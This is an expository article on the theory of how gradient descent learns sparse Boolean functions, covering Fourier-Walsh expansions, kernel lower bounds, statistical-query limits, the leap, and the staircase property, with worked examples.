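# How gradient descent learns sparse Boolean functions: staircases, leaps and the limits of feature learning

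## What are the targets, the networks and the test of success?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each chosen to lower the network's error on some examples. The method works well on images, text and much else, but it is hard to prove which functions it can learn and how much data and computation it needs. One branch of machine-learning theory studies a simplified case in which the inputs are strings of bits, the correct answer depends on only a few of those bits, and nothing in the network's design indicates which ones.

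Much of this work dates from 2021 or later and comes from Emmanuel Abbe, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, and coauthors including Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) gave three reasons for studying functions that depend on only a few input bits. First, methods with fixed features gain nothing from this sparsity. Second, neural networks can in principle gain from it, but the proofs give no efficient way to find the right weights. Third, some of these functions are far harder to learn than others that look just as complicated.

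### Inputs and sparse targets

An input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. Unless a result specifies otherwise, inputs are drawn from the uniform distribution on {−1,+1}^d, which means that each bit is an independent fair coin flip. The target function f assigns a number to every string, and the network has to reproduce f from examples, each consisting of an input x and its label f(x). Some theorems also allow a little random noise in the label. Labels can take values other than +1 and −1. For example, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ takes the values −2, 0 and 2.

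A target is sparse if it depends on only P of the d coordinates, with P much smaller than d. It can be written as f(x) = h(z), where z contains the P relevant bits. Computer scientists also call such a function a P-junta. Most theorems fix h and P and let d grow, so only the number of irrelevant bits increases. The set of relevant coordinates is called the support of the target, and the network has to learn which coordinates are in it.

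### The Fourier-Walsh expansion

Because xᵢ² = 1 for a ±1 bit, any function of such bits is a polynomial in which no variable appears squared. For a set S of coordinates, write χ_S(x) for the product of the bits in S, with χ_∅ = 1 for the empty set. Then

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^d subsets of the coordinates. This is the Fourier-Walsh expansion. Each product χ_S that appears with a non-zero coefficient f̂(S) is a monomial of the target, and its degree is the number of bits in S. The degree of the target is that of its largest monomial. A target with a single monomial is a parity, since the product is +1 exactly when an even number of its bits are −1.

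The monomials are orthogonal. Multiply χ_S by χ_T and every bit the two sets share cancels, which leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of them. If any bits remain, the product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so its average is 0. If none remain, S = T and the average is 1. Multiplying the expansion by χ_S and averaging over all inputs therefore removes every term but one:

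f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)].

So each coefficient is the correlation between the target and one parity. The expansion is also unique, because the 2^d parities span the space of functions on {−1,+1}^d, which has dimension 2^d. The full proofs are in O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021).

Take the majority of three bits, which returns whichever value occurs at least twice among x₁, x₂ and x₃. There are eight inputs.

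- The empty set has coefficient 0, because majority is +1 on four inputs and −1 on the other four.
- Majority agrees with x₁ on six inputs and disagrees on two, those where x₂ and x₃ both oppose x₁. The coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same.
- Flipping all three bits flips the majority but leaves x₁x₂ unchanged. Opposite inputs therefore cancel in the average, and every pair has coefficient 0.
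- The product x₁x₂x₃ equals the majority on the two inputs where all bits agree. On the other six, one dissenting bit gives the product the opposite sign. The coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½.

The result is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The second example is "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃", with −1 standing for true, as is usual in this field. The factor (1 − x₁)/2 equals 1 when x₁ is true and 0 otherwise, and (1 + x₁)/2 does the reverse. The function is therefore

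(1 − x₁)/2 · x₂ + (1 + x₁)/2 · x₃ = ½(x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ + x₁x₃).

Here x₁ decides which of the other bits counts, but it has no term of its own, so its correlation with the output is zero. It affects the output only through its products with x₂ and x₃.

Because the monomials are orthogonal, the average of f(x)² equals the sum of f's squared coefficients (Parseval's theorem). The average squared error is therefore the sum, over all monomials, of the squared gaps between the target's coefficients and the network's. A network that had learned only the linear part of majority, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), would have an error of (½)² = ¼. Orthogonality also lets researchers follow training one monomial at a time. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) plots the coefficients of the network's output against the training step to show which monomials the network had learned and when.

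This exactness is the main reason for working with bits. Every target equals a finite expansion, so its complexity can be defined precisely. For inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the other common choice, a similar expansion exists in Hermite polynomials, but it may have infinitely many terms. Bits also suit tasks in logic and arithmetic. When a computer adds two binary numbers, it combines two digits and a carry at each position. The new carry is the majority of the three, and the digit it writes down is their parity. The expansion is also used outside this line of theory. For instance, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) applies it to the architecture behind current language models. The drawback of the setting is that it is less realistic, since the inputs in real data are rarely independent of one another.

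### The network and its training

Most of the theorems concern a two-layer network,

F(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

Each of the N neurons computes a weighted sum ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ of all d input bits, adds a constant bⱼ (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as an S-shaped sigmoid. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by a number aⱼ. The vectors wⱼ are the first-layer weights, the numbers aⱼ are the second-layer weights, and N is the width. The network has N(d + 2) adjustable numbers. Some papers divide the output by N or leave out the biases. Training starts from random weights, and the networks are regular, meaning that their layout and the distribution of their starting weights are the same for all inputs and all neurons.

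The usual measure of error on one example is the square loss, ½(F(x) − f(x))². Online stochastic gradient descent, or online SGD, repeats one operation. It draws a new random input, compares the output with the label, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and discards the example. For the first layer the step is

wⱼ ← wⱼ + η (f(x) − F(x)) aⱼ σ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ) x,

where η is the step size and σ′ is the slope of σ. As each step uses up one example, the number of steps equals the number of samples. In a common variant each step averages over a batch of b fresh examples, and the number of samples is then b times the number of steps. Computing time is a separate quantity. A step requires about d operations for every neuron, so a network of fixed width that needs a number of steps proportional to d needs time proportional to d².

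Success means a small test error, E[(F(x) − f(x))²] ≤ ε, on fresh inputs from the same distribution. In the 2022 definition by Abbe and colleagues, the step sizes, the activation function σ and the distribution of the starting weights may depend on h, the function of the P relevant bits, but not on where those bits sit among the d. The same settings must reach error ε with probability at least 9/10 wherever the relevant bits are. This rule prevents anyone from building the location of those bits into the training procedure, but it leaves open how a practitioner would find good settings.

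### Overparameterisation and the search for the support

The networks in these theorems can be overparameterised, meaning far larger than their targets require. With d = 50 and N = 1000, the formula above gives 52,000 adjustable numbers, while the target may depend on only three bits. The 2022 definition allows any width from a constant that depends on the target and ε up to e^d, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ neurons for d = 100.

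The width can vary this much because the bounds hardly depend on it. In that paper the output has a factor of 1/N, which makes it an average over neurons, and extra neurons only make the average more accurate. The proof compares the real network with an idealised network of infinite width. One part of the gap between them shrinks like √(log N / N) as N grows. Elsewhere N appears only in the sum d + log N, which is at most 2d as long as N stays below e^d.

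Online SGD uses each example only once, so even a network with many weights cannot do well by memorising its examples. The loss on each new example, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the test error. When training makes several passes over a fixed set, a wide network may fit every training label without having found the relevant bits, so any theorem has to deal with both memorisation and the search for the support. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) describes this case as harder to analyse and leaves it for later work.

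With fresh examples, finding the support is the part of the problem that gets harder as d grows. Suppose the target is the product of three unknown bits out of 100. There are 161,700 possible triples. The product of a wrong triple matches the label on a random example half the time, so after 30 examples the expected number of wrong triples that still fit every label is 161,699/2³⁰, or about 0.00015. Thirty examples are therefore nearly always enough to determine the right triple. The hard part is computing it, because the obvious method checks every triple, and the number of sets of P coordinates grows like d^P. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) relies on a widely believed conjecture that, for any algorithm that learns the class of all P-bit targets, the exponent of d in the running time must grow in proportion to P. Once the support is known, the learner only has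 to fit a function with 2^P possible inputs, eight in this example, however large d is.

### Kernel methods and feature learning

A kernel method fixes its features, which are functions of the input, before training and then fits only the weights that combine them. A two-layer network does the same if its first layer stays frozen at its random starting values, since only the aⱼ change. Some networks that train every layer also behave like kernel methods. Abbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that this happens in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, which arises at very large width under a particular scaling of the weights, because each weight moves so little.

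Feature learning means that the first-layer weights move far enough to single out the relevant bits. The table shows the sizes of one neuron's weights when d = 10,000 and the target depends on x₁, x₂ and x₃. The value 0.2 is illustrative.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | … | x₁₀₀₀₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | … | 0.01 |
| After feature learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | … | 0.01 |
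| After kernel training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | … | 0.01 |

All weights start at size 1/√d, so the three relevant bits initially account for 3/10,000 of the variance of the neuron's weighted sum, and the rest is noise from irrelevant bits. After feature learning, the relevant bits account for about 11%. This share would be the same with a million input bits, because the size of the new weights doesn't depend on d. The second layer can then use neurons that respond to the relevant bits. A kernel method has no feature-learning stage, and the resources it needs grow as d raised to the degree of the target.

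In 2023 Abbe and colleagues proved, for Gaussian inputs and targets made of a single product, that the weights on the support reach a constant size while the others stay close to their starting values. The result covers only neurons whose random starting signs suit the target, and it requires a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time and caps the weights. Their experiments used ordinary SGD on binary inputs. With d = 50, N = 1000, batches of 100 examples and the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first layer aligned with the three relevant bits in under 5,000 steps.

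### How the theory counts cost

Results in this field describe how a quantity, such as the number of samples, grows with d, ignoring constant factors. A quantity is O(d²) if it is at most some constant times d² for all large d, Ω(d²) if it is at least some constant times d², and Θ(d²) if both hold. A tilde means logarithmic factors are ignored as well, so d² log³ d is Õ(d²). The constants may depend on P, ε and the function h, and they can be enormous. The proof technique of the 2022 paper gives a sample count proportional to d, but with a factor of e^(e^P), which is about 500 million at P = 3. The authors expected a better analysis to give a much smaller factor in some cases.

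Lower bounds need a precise description of what an algorithm may do. In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner chooses a bounded function q(x, y) of an input and its label. It receives the average of q over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. An algorithm's complexity is the number of queries it makes, together with the precision they require. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm may use only averages of the form E[g(x) y], the correlation of the label with a chosen function of the input. Gradient descent on the square loss belongs to this narrower class when it uses the average gradient over all inputs plus some noise, as *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) points out. In the update formula above, the label enters only by multiplying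 a function of x.

If labels take only the values +1 and −1 and the learner knows the input distribution, restricting it to correlational queries doesn't weaken it, since any q(x, y) has the form u(x) + v(x)y. With more label values, SQ algorithms can be more powerful than CSQ algorithms. For example, the label y = x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is not correlated with any single bit. An SQ algorithm can square the label, which a CSQ algorithm cannot do, and y² = 2 + 2x₃ reveals x₃. A lower bound against CSQ algorithms is therefore weaker than one against all SQ algorithms.

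Neither class strictly contains online SGD, which uses one raw example at a time rather than an average. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) treats SQ hardness as hardness for any gradient-based algorithm, on the grounds that statistical queries can capture gradients. Abbe and colleagues (2023) were more careful. They stated their lower bounds for CSQ algorithms and for noisy gradient descent on the average loss, and observed that a regular network trained with online SGD seems to face similar limits, but could not explain why.

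## What can kernel methods and specially built networks learn?

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe and colleagues started from two extreme cases that theorists already understood well. The first is networks that behave like kernel methods, which become much less efficient as the degree of the target rises. The second is networks whose designer may choose every connection and initial weight. These can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn, but they are very different from the networks people use.

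### The lower bound for linear methods

Kernel methods and two-layer networks with a frozen first layer are linear methods, which means they fit a weighted sum of q fixed features. They choose the weights that minimise the error on n training examples plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The number of features q is usually infinite for a kernel method and equals the width N for the network.

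Any part of the weight vector that doesn't affect the predictions on the n training inputs only adds to the penalty, so the best fit has no such part. The fitted function therefore lies in a space whose dimension is at most the smaller of n and q. This space depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so it is the same for every target.

The lower bound follows by counting dimensions. Suppose the target is a product of D unknown bits, so that it is one of the M = C(d, D) monomials of degree D. Let T be a space of functions of dimension r, with an orthonormal basis g₁, …, g_r. The share of a monomial χ_S that functions in T can reproduce is the sum of E[g_k χ_S]² over k. Now add these shares over all M monomials. By Parseval's theorem each g_k contributes at most 1, so the total is at most r and the average share is at most r/M. The squared error, averaged over all M possible targets,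 is then at least 1 − r/M. A linear method with average error ε must therefore satisfy

min(n, q) ≥ (1 − ε) · C(d, D),

and for fixed D the binomial coefficient grows like d^D/D!.

With d = 100 and D = 4, there are 3,921,225 monomials. An average error of ½ requires about 1.96 million examples and at least as many features. With 10,000 examples, the average error is at least 0.997, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

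Easier terms in the target do not reduce the number of examples and features a linear method needs. Take x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, with the four bits in unknown positions among 100. Deleting all monomials of degree other than four from the functions in T leaves a space of dimension at most r, so the same count applies to the last term alone. An average squared error below ½, against 4 for always predicting zero, still takes about 1.96 million examples and features. A learner that can choose each correlation after seeing earlier results needs only 394. It can find x₁ by correlating the label with each of the 100 bits, then x₂ by trying the 99 products of x₁ with another bit, and so on. A linear method cannot do this, because its features do not depend on the labels.

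Abbe and colleagues proved a general version for any target together with all the functions obtained by permuting its inputs. If m monomials of degree D carry half of the target's variance, then reducing the average error to (1 − c)/2 of that variance requires min(n, q) ≥ (c/m) · C(d, D). Kernel methods attain this rate for fixed D. For staircases like the one above whose length grows with d, linear methods need more than polynomially many examples, but two-layer networks can still learn them from polynomially many if the length grows slowly.

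The bound is an average over the possible positions of the relevant bits, so a kernel built to favour certain bits can do well when those bits are the relevant ones. A kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs treats all bits alike, so its expected error is the same for every position and the bound holds for each target separately. The argument also doesn't depend on how the training inputs are chosen, so a clever choice doesn't help.

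### Finding the relevant directions from a kernel fit

The lower bound limits how well the fitted function predicts, but a researcher can still learn a good deal by examining that function, as Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. Their method fits an ordinary kernel regression and computes the gradient of the fitted function at every training input. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to get a d × d matrix, then averages these matrices. The leading eigenvectors of the average are the directions in which the fitted function changes most.

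The targets depend on r unknown directions, each a weighted sum of the input bits. With n = d^(p+δ) examples, for δ between 0 and 1, the kernel fit reproduces the part of the target of degree p or less and misses the rest. By the theorem, the top r eigenvectors recover the r directions as d grows if the gradients of this low-degree part span all of them.

For example, let z₁ and z₂ be two unknown weighted sums of the bits and let the target be z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1). The target has degree 4, so accurate prediction with a kernel takes on the order of d⁴ examples. Its degree-2 part is z₁z₂, whose gradient in terms of z₁ and z₂ is (z₂, z₁). The direction of this gradient changes with the input, so the averaged matrix contains both directions, and somewhat more than d² examples are enough to find them. If the low-degree part were z₁ + z₂, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the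 matrix would contain only one direction.

Once the directions are known, the learner can stretch the inputs along them and fit the kernel again. This procedure is called a Recursive Feature Machine. In experiments with d = 100, the first fit found the directions even though its test error was still fairly large, and further rounds reduced the error substantially.

This does not contradict the lower bound. The first fit has a large error, as the bound requires, and the second uses a kernel that depends on the labels through the first fit, so it is no longer a method with fixed features. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues does not cover targets that depend on only a few bits, because it assumes that no single bit carries much of the relevant directions. They tested such cases only by experiment, using directions made of about four bits each, and concluded that recovery probably holds more widely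 than they could prove.

### Networks that run other algorithms

At the opposite extreme, Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some algorithm can learn a family of Boolean functions in polynomial time, then a network of polynomial size can learn it to essentially the same accuracy by SGD with one example per step. The designer chooses the architecture and initial weights without knowing which function in the family is the target. The result still holds if every weight update has small random errors.

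The proof constructs a network that runs the other algorithm. To do this, the network needs circuits that training leaves unchanged and a memory that training can rewrite.

The circuits rely on an unusual activation function. It cubes inputs between −1 and 1, and is constant at −2 for inputs below −1.5 and at 2 for inputs above 1.5. A neuron represents "false" as −2 and "true" as 2. To compute AND, a neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The activation function is flat at all of these values, so its slope there is zero. The gradient contains this slope as a factor, so it is also zero, and SGD never changes the circuit.

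Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from that weight to the network's output, and a control neuron on each path can close it by moving a neuron on the path to a point where its activation function has zero slope. While both paths are closed, the weight does not change. If the circuits open a path and the network's output is wrong, one SGD step with the right step size multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the stored bit.

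When the network's output is correct, the loss is zero and no weight changes, so the network cannot store the example. During the learning phase, it therefore uses a random input bit as a guess of the label and outputs the opposite. When the guess is right, the output is wrong and the network can store the example. About half the examples are lost because the guess is wrong, so the network needs about twice as many as the original algorithm.

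Abbe and Sandon illustrate the construction with parities. Multiplying two inputs bit by bit also multiplies their labels, so a learner that has stored d independent examples can compute the label of any other input. For d = 100, the network needs d(d + 1) = 10,100 bits of memory to store these examples and must go through about 2d = 200 examples to collect them. This works for parities of any degree, including dense ones, which no efficient SQ algorithm can learn.

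### Batch size and gradient precision

The parity network depends on being trained on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon also proved that noisy gradient descent on the average loss cannot learn random monomials whose degree grows with d if the network size, number of steps and other settings are polynomial in d. This holds for any architecture and initial weights.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out where the change happens. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of learning from samples. Let b be the batch size and ρ the precision, meaning that the computer rounds each gradient entry to a multiple of ρ.

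- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can run any algorithm that learns from samples.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log d, SGD with polynomially many steps and weights can do no more than an SQ algorithm.
- At any batch size, SGD can run any SQ algorithm, given enough precision.

For example, when ρ = 0.001, SGD has its full power with batches of up to 124 examples and only SQ power with batches of several million or more. The theorems do not settle what happens for batch sizes in between.

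The first condition arises because the average of b yes-or-no answers is a multiple of 1/b, so a sufficiently precise average gives the exact number of yeses. The learner can use this to count the examples in a batch that begin with a certain string of bits. It lengthens the string over successive batches until exactly one example matches, then reads off that example's remaining bits. The average over a batch differs from the average over all inputs by about 1/√b. When the batch is so large that this difference is well below the rounding error, the learner gets no more information than a statistical query would give it.

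A gradient step can also carry out such a query. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the model is F(x) = 1 − ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ(x) holds the quantities to be averaged and w starts at zero. The model initially outputs 1 on every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient of the square loss, and each contributes −Φ(x). After one step of size 1, w equals the batch average of Φ(x), with label-1 examples counted as zero. A similar model handles label 1, and the full construction chains many such models together.

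The authors did not think their constructions resemble modern deep learning, because the networks need very specific initial weights that in effect contain the learning algorithm. But the theorems show that any proof of a limit on what SGD can learn from small batches has to assume something about the architecture or the initial weights.

### The cost of treating all inputs alike

In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) stated such an assumption in terms of symmetry. A training method is equivariant under a transformation g of the inputs, such as a reordering of the bits, if applying g to every training input and to the test input x does not change the distribution of the method's prediction. They call a method regular if it is equivariant under a large group G of transformations.

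Ordinary fully connected networks of any depth satisfy this. If the first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution, training is equivariant under all reorderings of the bits. If that distribution is also symmetric around zero, training is equivariant under sign flips, and if it is Gaussian as well, under rotations. Equivariance is a property of the training method, so the trained network may still respond very differently to x₁ and x₂. The emulating networks lack this property because their initial weights give each input bit its own place in memory.

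Equivariance has a cost. A method that learns x₁x₂x₃x₄ must learn every other product of four bits equally well with the same settings, which for d = 100 means all 3.9 million of them. Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure the difficulty by the G-alignment of the target f,

𝒞 = max over h of E_g[ (E_x[f(g(x)) h(x)])² ], with E[h²] = 1.

This is the largest average squared correlation that a single function h can have with a randomly transformed copy of the target. For a product of D bits, with reorderings as the transformations, it is 1/C(d, D), by the same counting as in the bound for linear methods.

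Their theorem concerns noisy gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to every weight at each step and caps the network's gradients at length R. With step size η, the probability that T steps reduce the error by ε below that of always predicting zero is at most

(ηR/2τ) · √(T𝒞) + 𝒞/ε.

With ηR/τ = 1, d = 100 and a product of four bits, reaching a success probability of ½ takes about 3.9 million steps. The proof compares the real run with one in which every label is zero. If 𝒞 is small, then for most positions of the relevant bits the gradients of the two runs differ so little that the noise hides the difference. The run with zero labels contains no information about the target, so the real run learns almost nothing about it either.

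One application determines which targets such a network can predict at least slightly better than by always outputting zero. For symmetric initial weights and a polynomial budget, these are the targets with a non-negligible coefficient on a monomial whose degree is bounded or within a constant of d. A two-layer network can achieve this whenever a deeper one can. The requirement is weak, since a network can meet it on a target made of x₁ plus a dense parity by learning only x₁.

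These bounds rely on the added noise and on the input distribution having the same symmetry as the training method, which is rare in real data. For SGD without added noise, Abbe and Boix-Adserà had to make the cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels. If so, a fully connected network with symmetric initial weights cannot learn the sum of all d bits modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time. By sign-flip symmetry, a network that learned this sum would also learn it with an unknown sign in front of each bit, which would solve the noisy parity problem.

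For sparse targets, the lower bound from symmetry depends on the leap rather than the degree. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any monomial adds when the monomials are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For example, x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ has leap 3. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that if the leap k is at least 2, noisy gradient descent on a network of any depth needs on the order of d^k steps to reach a small error, when the step size, the cap and the noise level stay constant. The proof treats the bits that are reachable in smaller leaps as already known and applies the symmetry argument to the rest. The four-term staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1, so this theorem does not rule out a network learning it far more efficiently than a linear method can.

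## How can simple terms lead a network to complicated ones?

The lower bounds leave open whether an ordinary network can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ efficiently. In *The staircase property* (2021), Abbe and colleagues trained a fairly standard network on a longer target of this kind, then proved that a simplified network can learn a large class of such targets.

### An experiment with 30 bits

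The experiment compared two targets on d = 30 input bits. One was the single monomial x₁x₂⋯x₁₀. The other was the staircase

S₁₀(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

which has the same monomial as its last term. The network had five layers of width 40 and used the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It was a residual network, meaning that each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Abbe and colleagues trained all the layers with SGD on the square loss, with a constant step size and the same settings for both targets.

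The network fitted the staircase almost perfectly, but on the single monomial it never did noticeably better than always predicting zero. So adding nine simpler terms to the target made the tenth learnable.

During training on the staircase, the Fourier coefficients of the network's output on the products x₁, x₁x₂, and so on up to x₁⋯x₁₀ rose in order of degree, lowest first. When trained on the single monomial instead, the network learned none of these products.

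The number of candidates helps to explain the difference. There are 30,045,015 products of ten bits out of 30, and finding one with nine of the ten right bits does not help, because its correlation with the target is zero. With the staircase, a search that adds one bit at a time needs to compute only 255 correlations. The network does not carry out this search explicitly, but its coefficients rise in an order that fits the idea that each product it has learned makes the next one easier to find.

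Abbe and colleagues pointed to similar behaviour in earlier experiments on real data sets, where simple networks trained with SGD first fitted a linear classifier and then gradually improved on it.

### The staircase property

The authors turned this pattern into a condition on the target. For a number M > 1, a target f has the [1/M, M]-staircase property if it meets two requirements:

- Every non-zero coefficient f̂(S) has an absolute value between 1/M and M.
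- For every monomial of degree two or more, removing some one of its bits gives another monomial of f.

If we apply the second requirement repeatedly, we can reduce any monomial in the target to a single bit by removing one bit at a time, and every monomial along the way is also in the target. The target may contain several such chains, which may branch, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₃x₄.

| Target | Staircase property? | Reason |
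|---|---|---|
| S₁₀ | Yes, for any M > 1 | Each product extends the one before by one bit |
| If x₁ then x₂ else x₃: ½(x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂ + x₁x₃) | Yes, with M = 2 | x₁x₂ extends x₂, and x₁x₃ extends x₃ |
| Majority of three: ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) | No | x₁x₂x₃ needs one of the pairs, and all pairs have coefficient 0 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | No | x₁x₂ needs x₁ or x₂ |
| AND of D bits: 1 if all are −1, otherwise 0 | Yes, with M = 2^D | All 2^D possible monomials appear, each with coefficient ±2^(−D) |

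The "if" function has the staircase property even though x₁ has no term of its own, because the chains reach x₁ through the other two bits. Majority lacks the property even though it correlates with each of its bits, but it does have the merged-staircase property, a looser condition that lets a monomial build on several earlier ones together.

The AND function shows why the definition limits the size of the coefficients. With D = 20, the function has more than a million monomials, each with a coefficient of about one millionth. An average over n examples typically differs from the true value by about 1/√n when the labels are of size 1, so distinguishing a coefficient of 1/M from zero takes on the order of M² examples. A learner for the whole class therefore needs more samples as M grows, and also as the number of monomials, s, grows.

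### A network that multiplies by squaring

The theorem concerns a network with L layers of W neurons and sparse random connections. Each neuron connects to each of the d input bits, and to an extra input that always equals 1, with one small probability. It connects to each neuron in the previous layer with another. The input bits therefore feed into every layer. A neuron v multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds them up, squares the sum and adds a bias:

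f_v(x) = (Σ_u a_u f_u(x))² + b_v.

The network's output is the sum of f_v(x) over all neurons in all layers. The network is regular, because the same random rule produces all connections of a given type, and all weights start at zero. An earlier theorem about learning Boolean circuits layer by layer required a network whose architecture matched the circuit.

Squaring lets a neuron multiply. If it receives two signals u and v, each a product of bits and so equal to ±1, then

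(a₁u + a₂v)² + b = 2a₁a₂ · uv + (a₁² + a₂² + b).

When b = −(a₁² + a₂²), only the product uv remains. The neuron then computes a multiple of x₁ if u = 1 and v = x₁, and a multiple of x₁x₂x₃ if u = x₁x₂ and v = x₃.

Neurons with more than two signals are less useful. The square contains a product for every pair of signals, so a neuron with three signals cannot produce two of these products without the third. Sparse connections make such neurons rare but require a very wide network.

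To roughly estimate the required width W for d = 30, suppose each first-layer neuron connects to each input with probability p. About Wp² neurons receive a particular pair of inputs, such as x₁ and x₂. Counting the constant, there are 31 inputs and 4,495 ways to choose three of them, so about 4,495 · Wp³ neurons receive three inputs. For the first number to be at least 1 and the second at most 1, p must be at most 1/4,495, so W must be at least 20 million. The network in the experiment had a width of 40.

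### Training one neuron at a time

Training goes through the layers in order and through the neurons of each layer one by one. It has three stages for each neuron, during which all other weights stay frozen:

1. Add a small random number to each of the neuron's weights and to its bias.
2. Run SGD on these numbers alone, with a fresh batch of examples at each step, until the gradient is close to zero.
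3. Set every weight that is still very small to exactly zero.

Each neuron is trained only once. The loss is the square loss plus a penalty on the squares of the weights. Abbe and colleagues use different penalty strengths for weights on inputs and weights on neurons, but a single strength λ is enough to show the mechanism.

Take a neuron that receives two ±1 signals u and v, and let c be the coefficient of uv in the part of the target that the network has not yet learned. Once the bias has cancelled the constant, the neuron's weights affect the loss only through

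½(c − 2a₁a₂)² + ½λ(a₁² + a₂²).

The gradient of this expression is zero at a₁ = a₂ = 0, however large c is, so a neuron that started at exactly zero would never move. This is why training first adds random numbers. Near zero, gradient descent changes a₁ at the rate 2ca₂ − λa₁ and a₂ at the rate 2ca₁ − λa₂. If c is larger than λ/2, the sum a₁ + a₂ grows at a rate proportional to 2c − λ, and the difference a₁ − a₂ shrinks. If c is below −λ/2, the difference grows and the sum shrinks. If |c| is smaller than λ/2, both shrink and the weights return to zero. When the weights do grow, they settle at equal size, and the neuron's output is uv times a coefficient that is λ/2 closer to zero than c.

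For example, let λ = 0.01 and let the target be x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

- A first-layer neuron that receives 1 and x₁ has c = 1. Its weights grow to about 0.705, its bias goes to −0.995, and it outputs 0.995x₁.
- A neuron that receives 1 and x₂ has c = 0, because the target has no x₂ term. Its weights shrink back, and the last stage sets them to zero.
- A neuron that receives x₁ and x₂ learns 0.995x₁x₂ directly.
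- A later neuron that also receives 1 and x₁ has c = 0.005. This is no larger than λ/2, so it stays at zero and does not duplicate the earlier one.
- In the second layer, a neuron that receives x₃ and the output of the x₁x₂ neuron learns about 0.995x₁x₂x₃.

The network ends up with an error of about 0.005 on each of three coefficients, so its average squared error is about 3 · 0.005² = 0.000075. Always predicting zero gives an average squared error of 3.

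No first-layer neuron can produce x₁x₂x₃, because the square of a weighted sum of bits contains products of at most two bits. The second layer can produce it only because a first-layer neuron already computes x₁x₂. That neuron kept its weights because its output goes directly into the network's output, where it reduces the loss. If the target had no x₁x₂ term, the neuron's weights would have shrunk to zero, and the second layer would have had no x₁x₂ to multiply by x₃.

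If an earlier neuron computes its product with a coefficient of size κ, a neuron that builds on it escapes from zero only when |c| is larger than λ/(2κ). The lower limit on the coefficients means that both |c| and κ can be as small as about 1/M, so λ has to be small compared with 1/M².

### What the theorem guarantees and what it leaves out

Abbe and colleagues proved that this procedure learns any target with s monomials and the [1/M, M]-staircase property, using time and samples polynomial in d, s and M. The degree does not appear separately in the bound. The full staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁⋯x_d has degree d but only d monomials, all with coefficient 1, so the network learns it in polynomial time, which a linear method cannot do. Earlier theorems about deep networks with squaring neurons, trained with SGD on all layers together, covered degrees up to about log d, but for a different class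 of targets. Neither class contains the other.

The theorem's training procedure is far from standard SGD. It trains neurons one at a time, never retrains them, and deletes small weights. The experiment instead started a ReLU network from random Gaussian weights and updated them together. Its results suggest that ordinary training learns staircase functions in a similar way, but the theorem does not prove this.

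The theorem also doesn't show that the staircase property is necessary. The target x₁x₂ lacks the property, but a first-layer neuron that receives both bits learns it. The target x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ lacks it too, but a second-layer neuron can multiply the outputs of two first-layer neurons. The paper also gives a wider definition of hierarchical functions that goes beyond adding one bit at a time and covers, for example, sparse parities of biased bits. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) defines a broader class of hierarchical staircase functions. The original staircases belong to this class and have "local degree 2", because each monomial is the product of an earlier one and a single bit.

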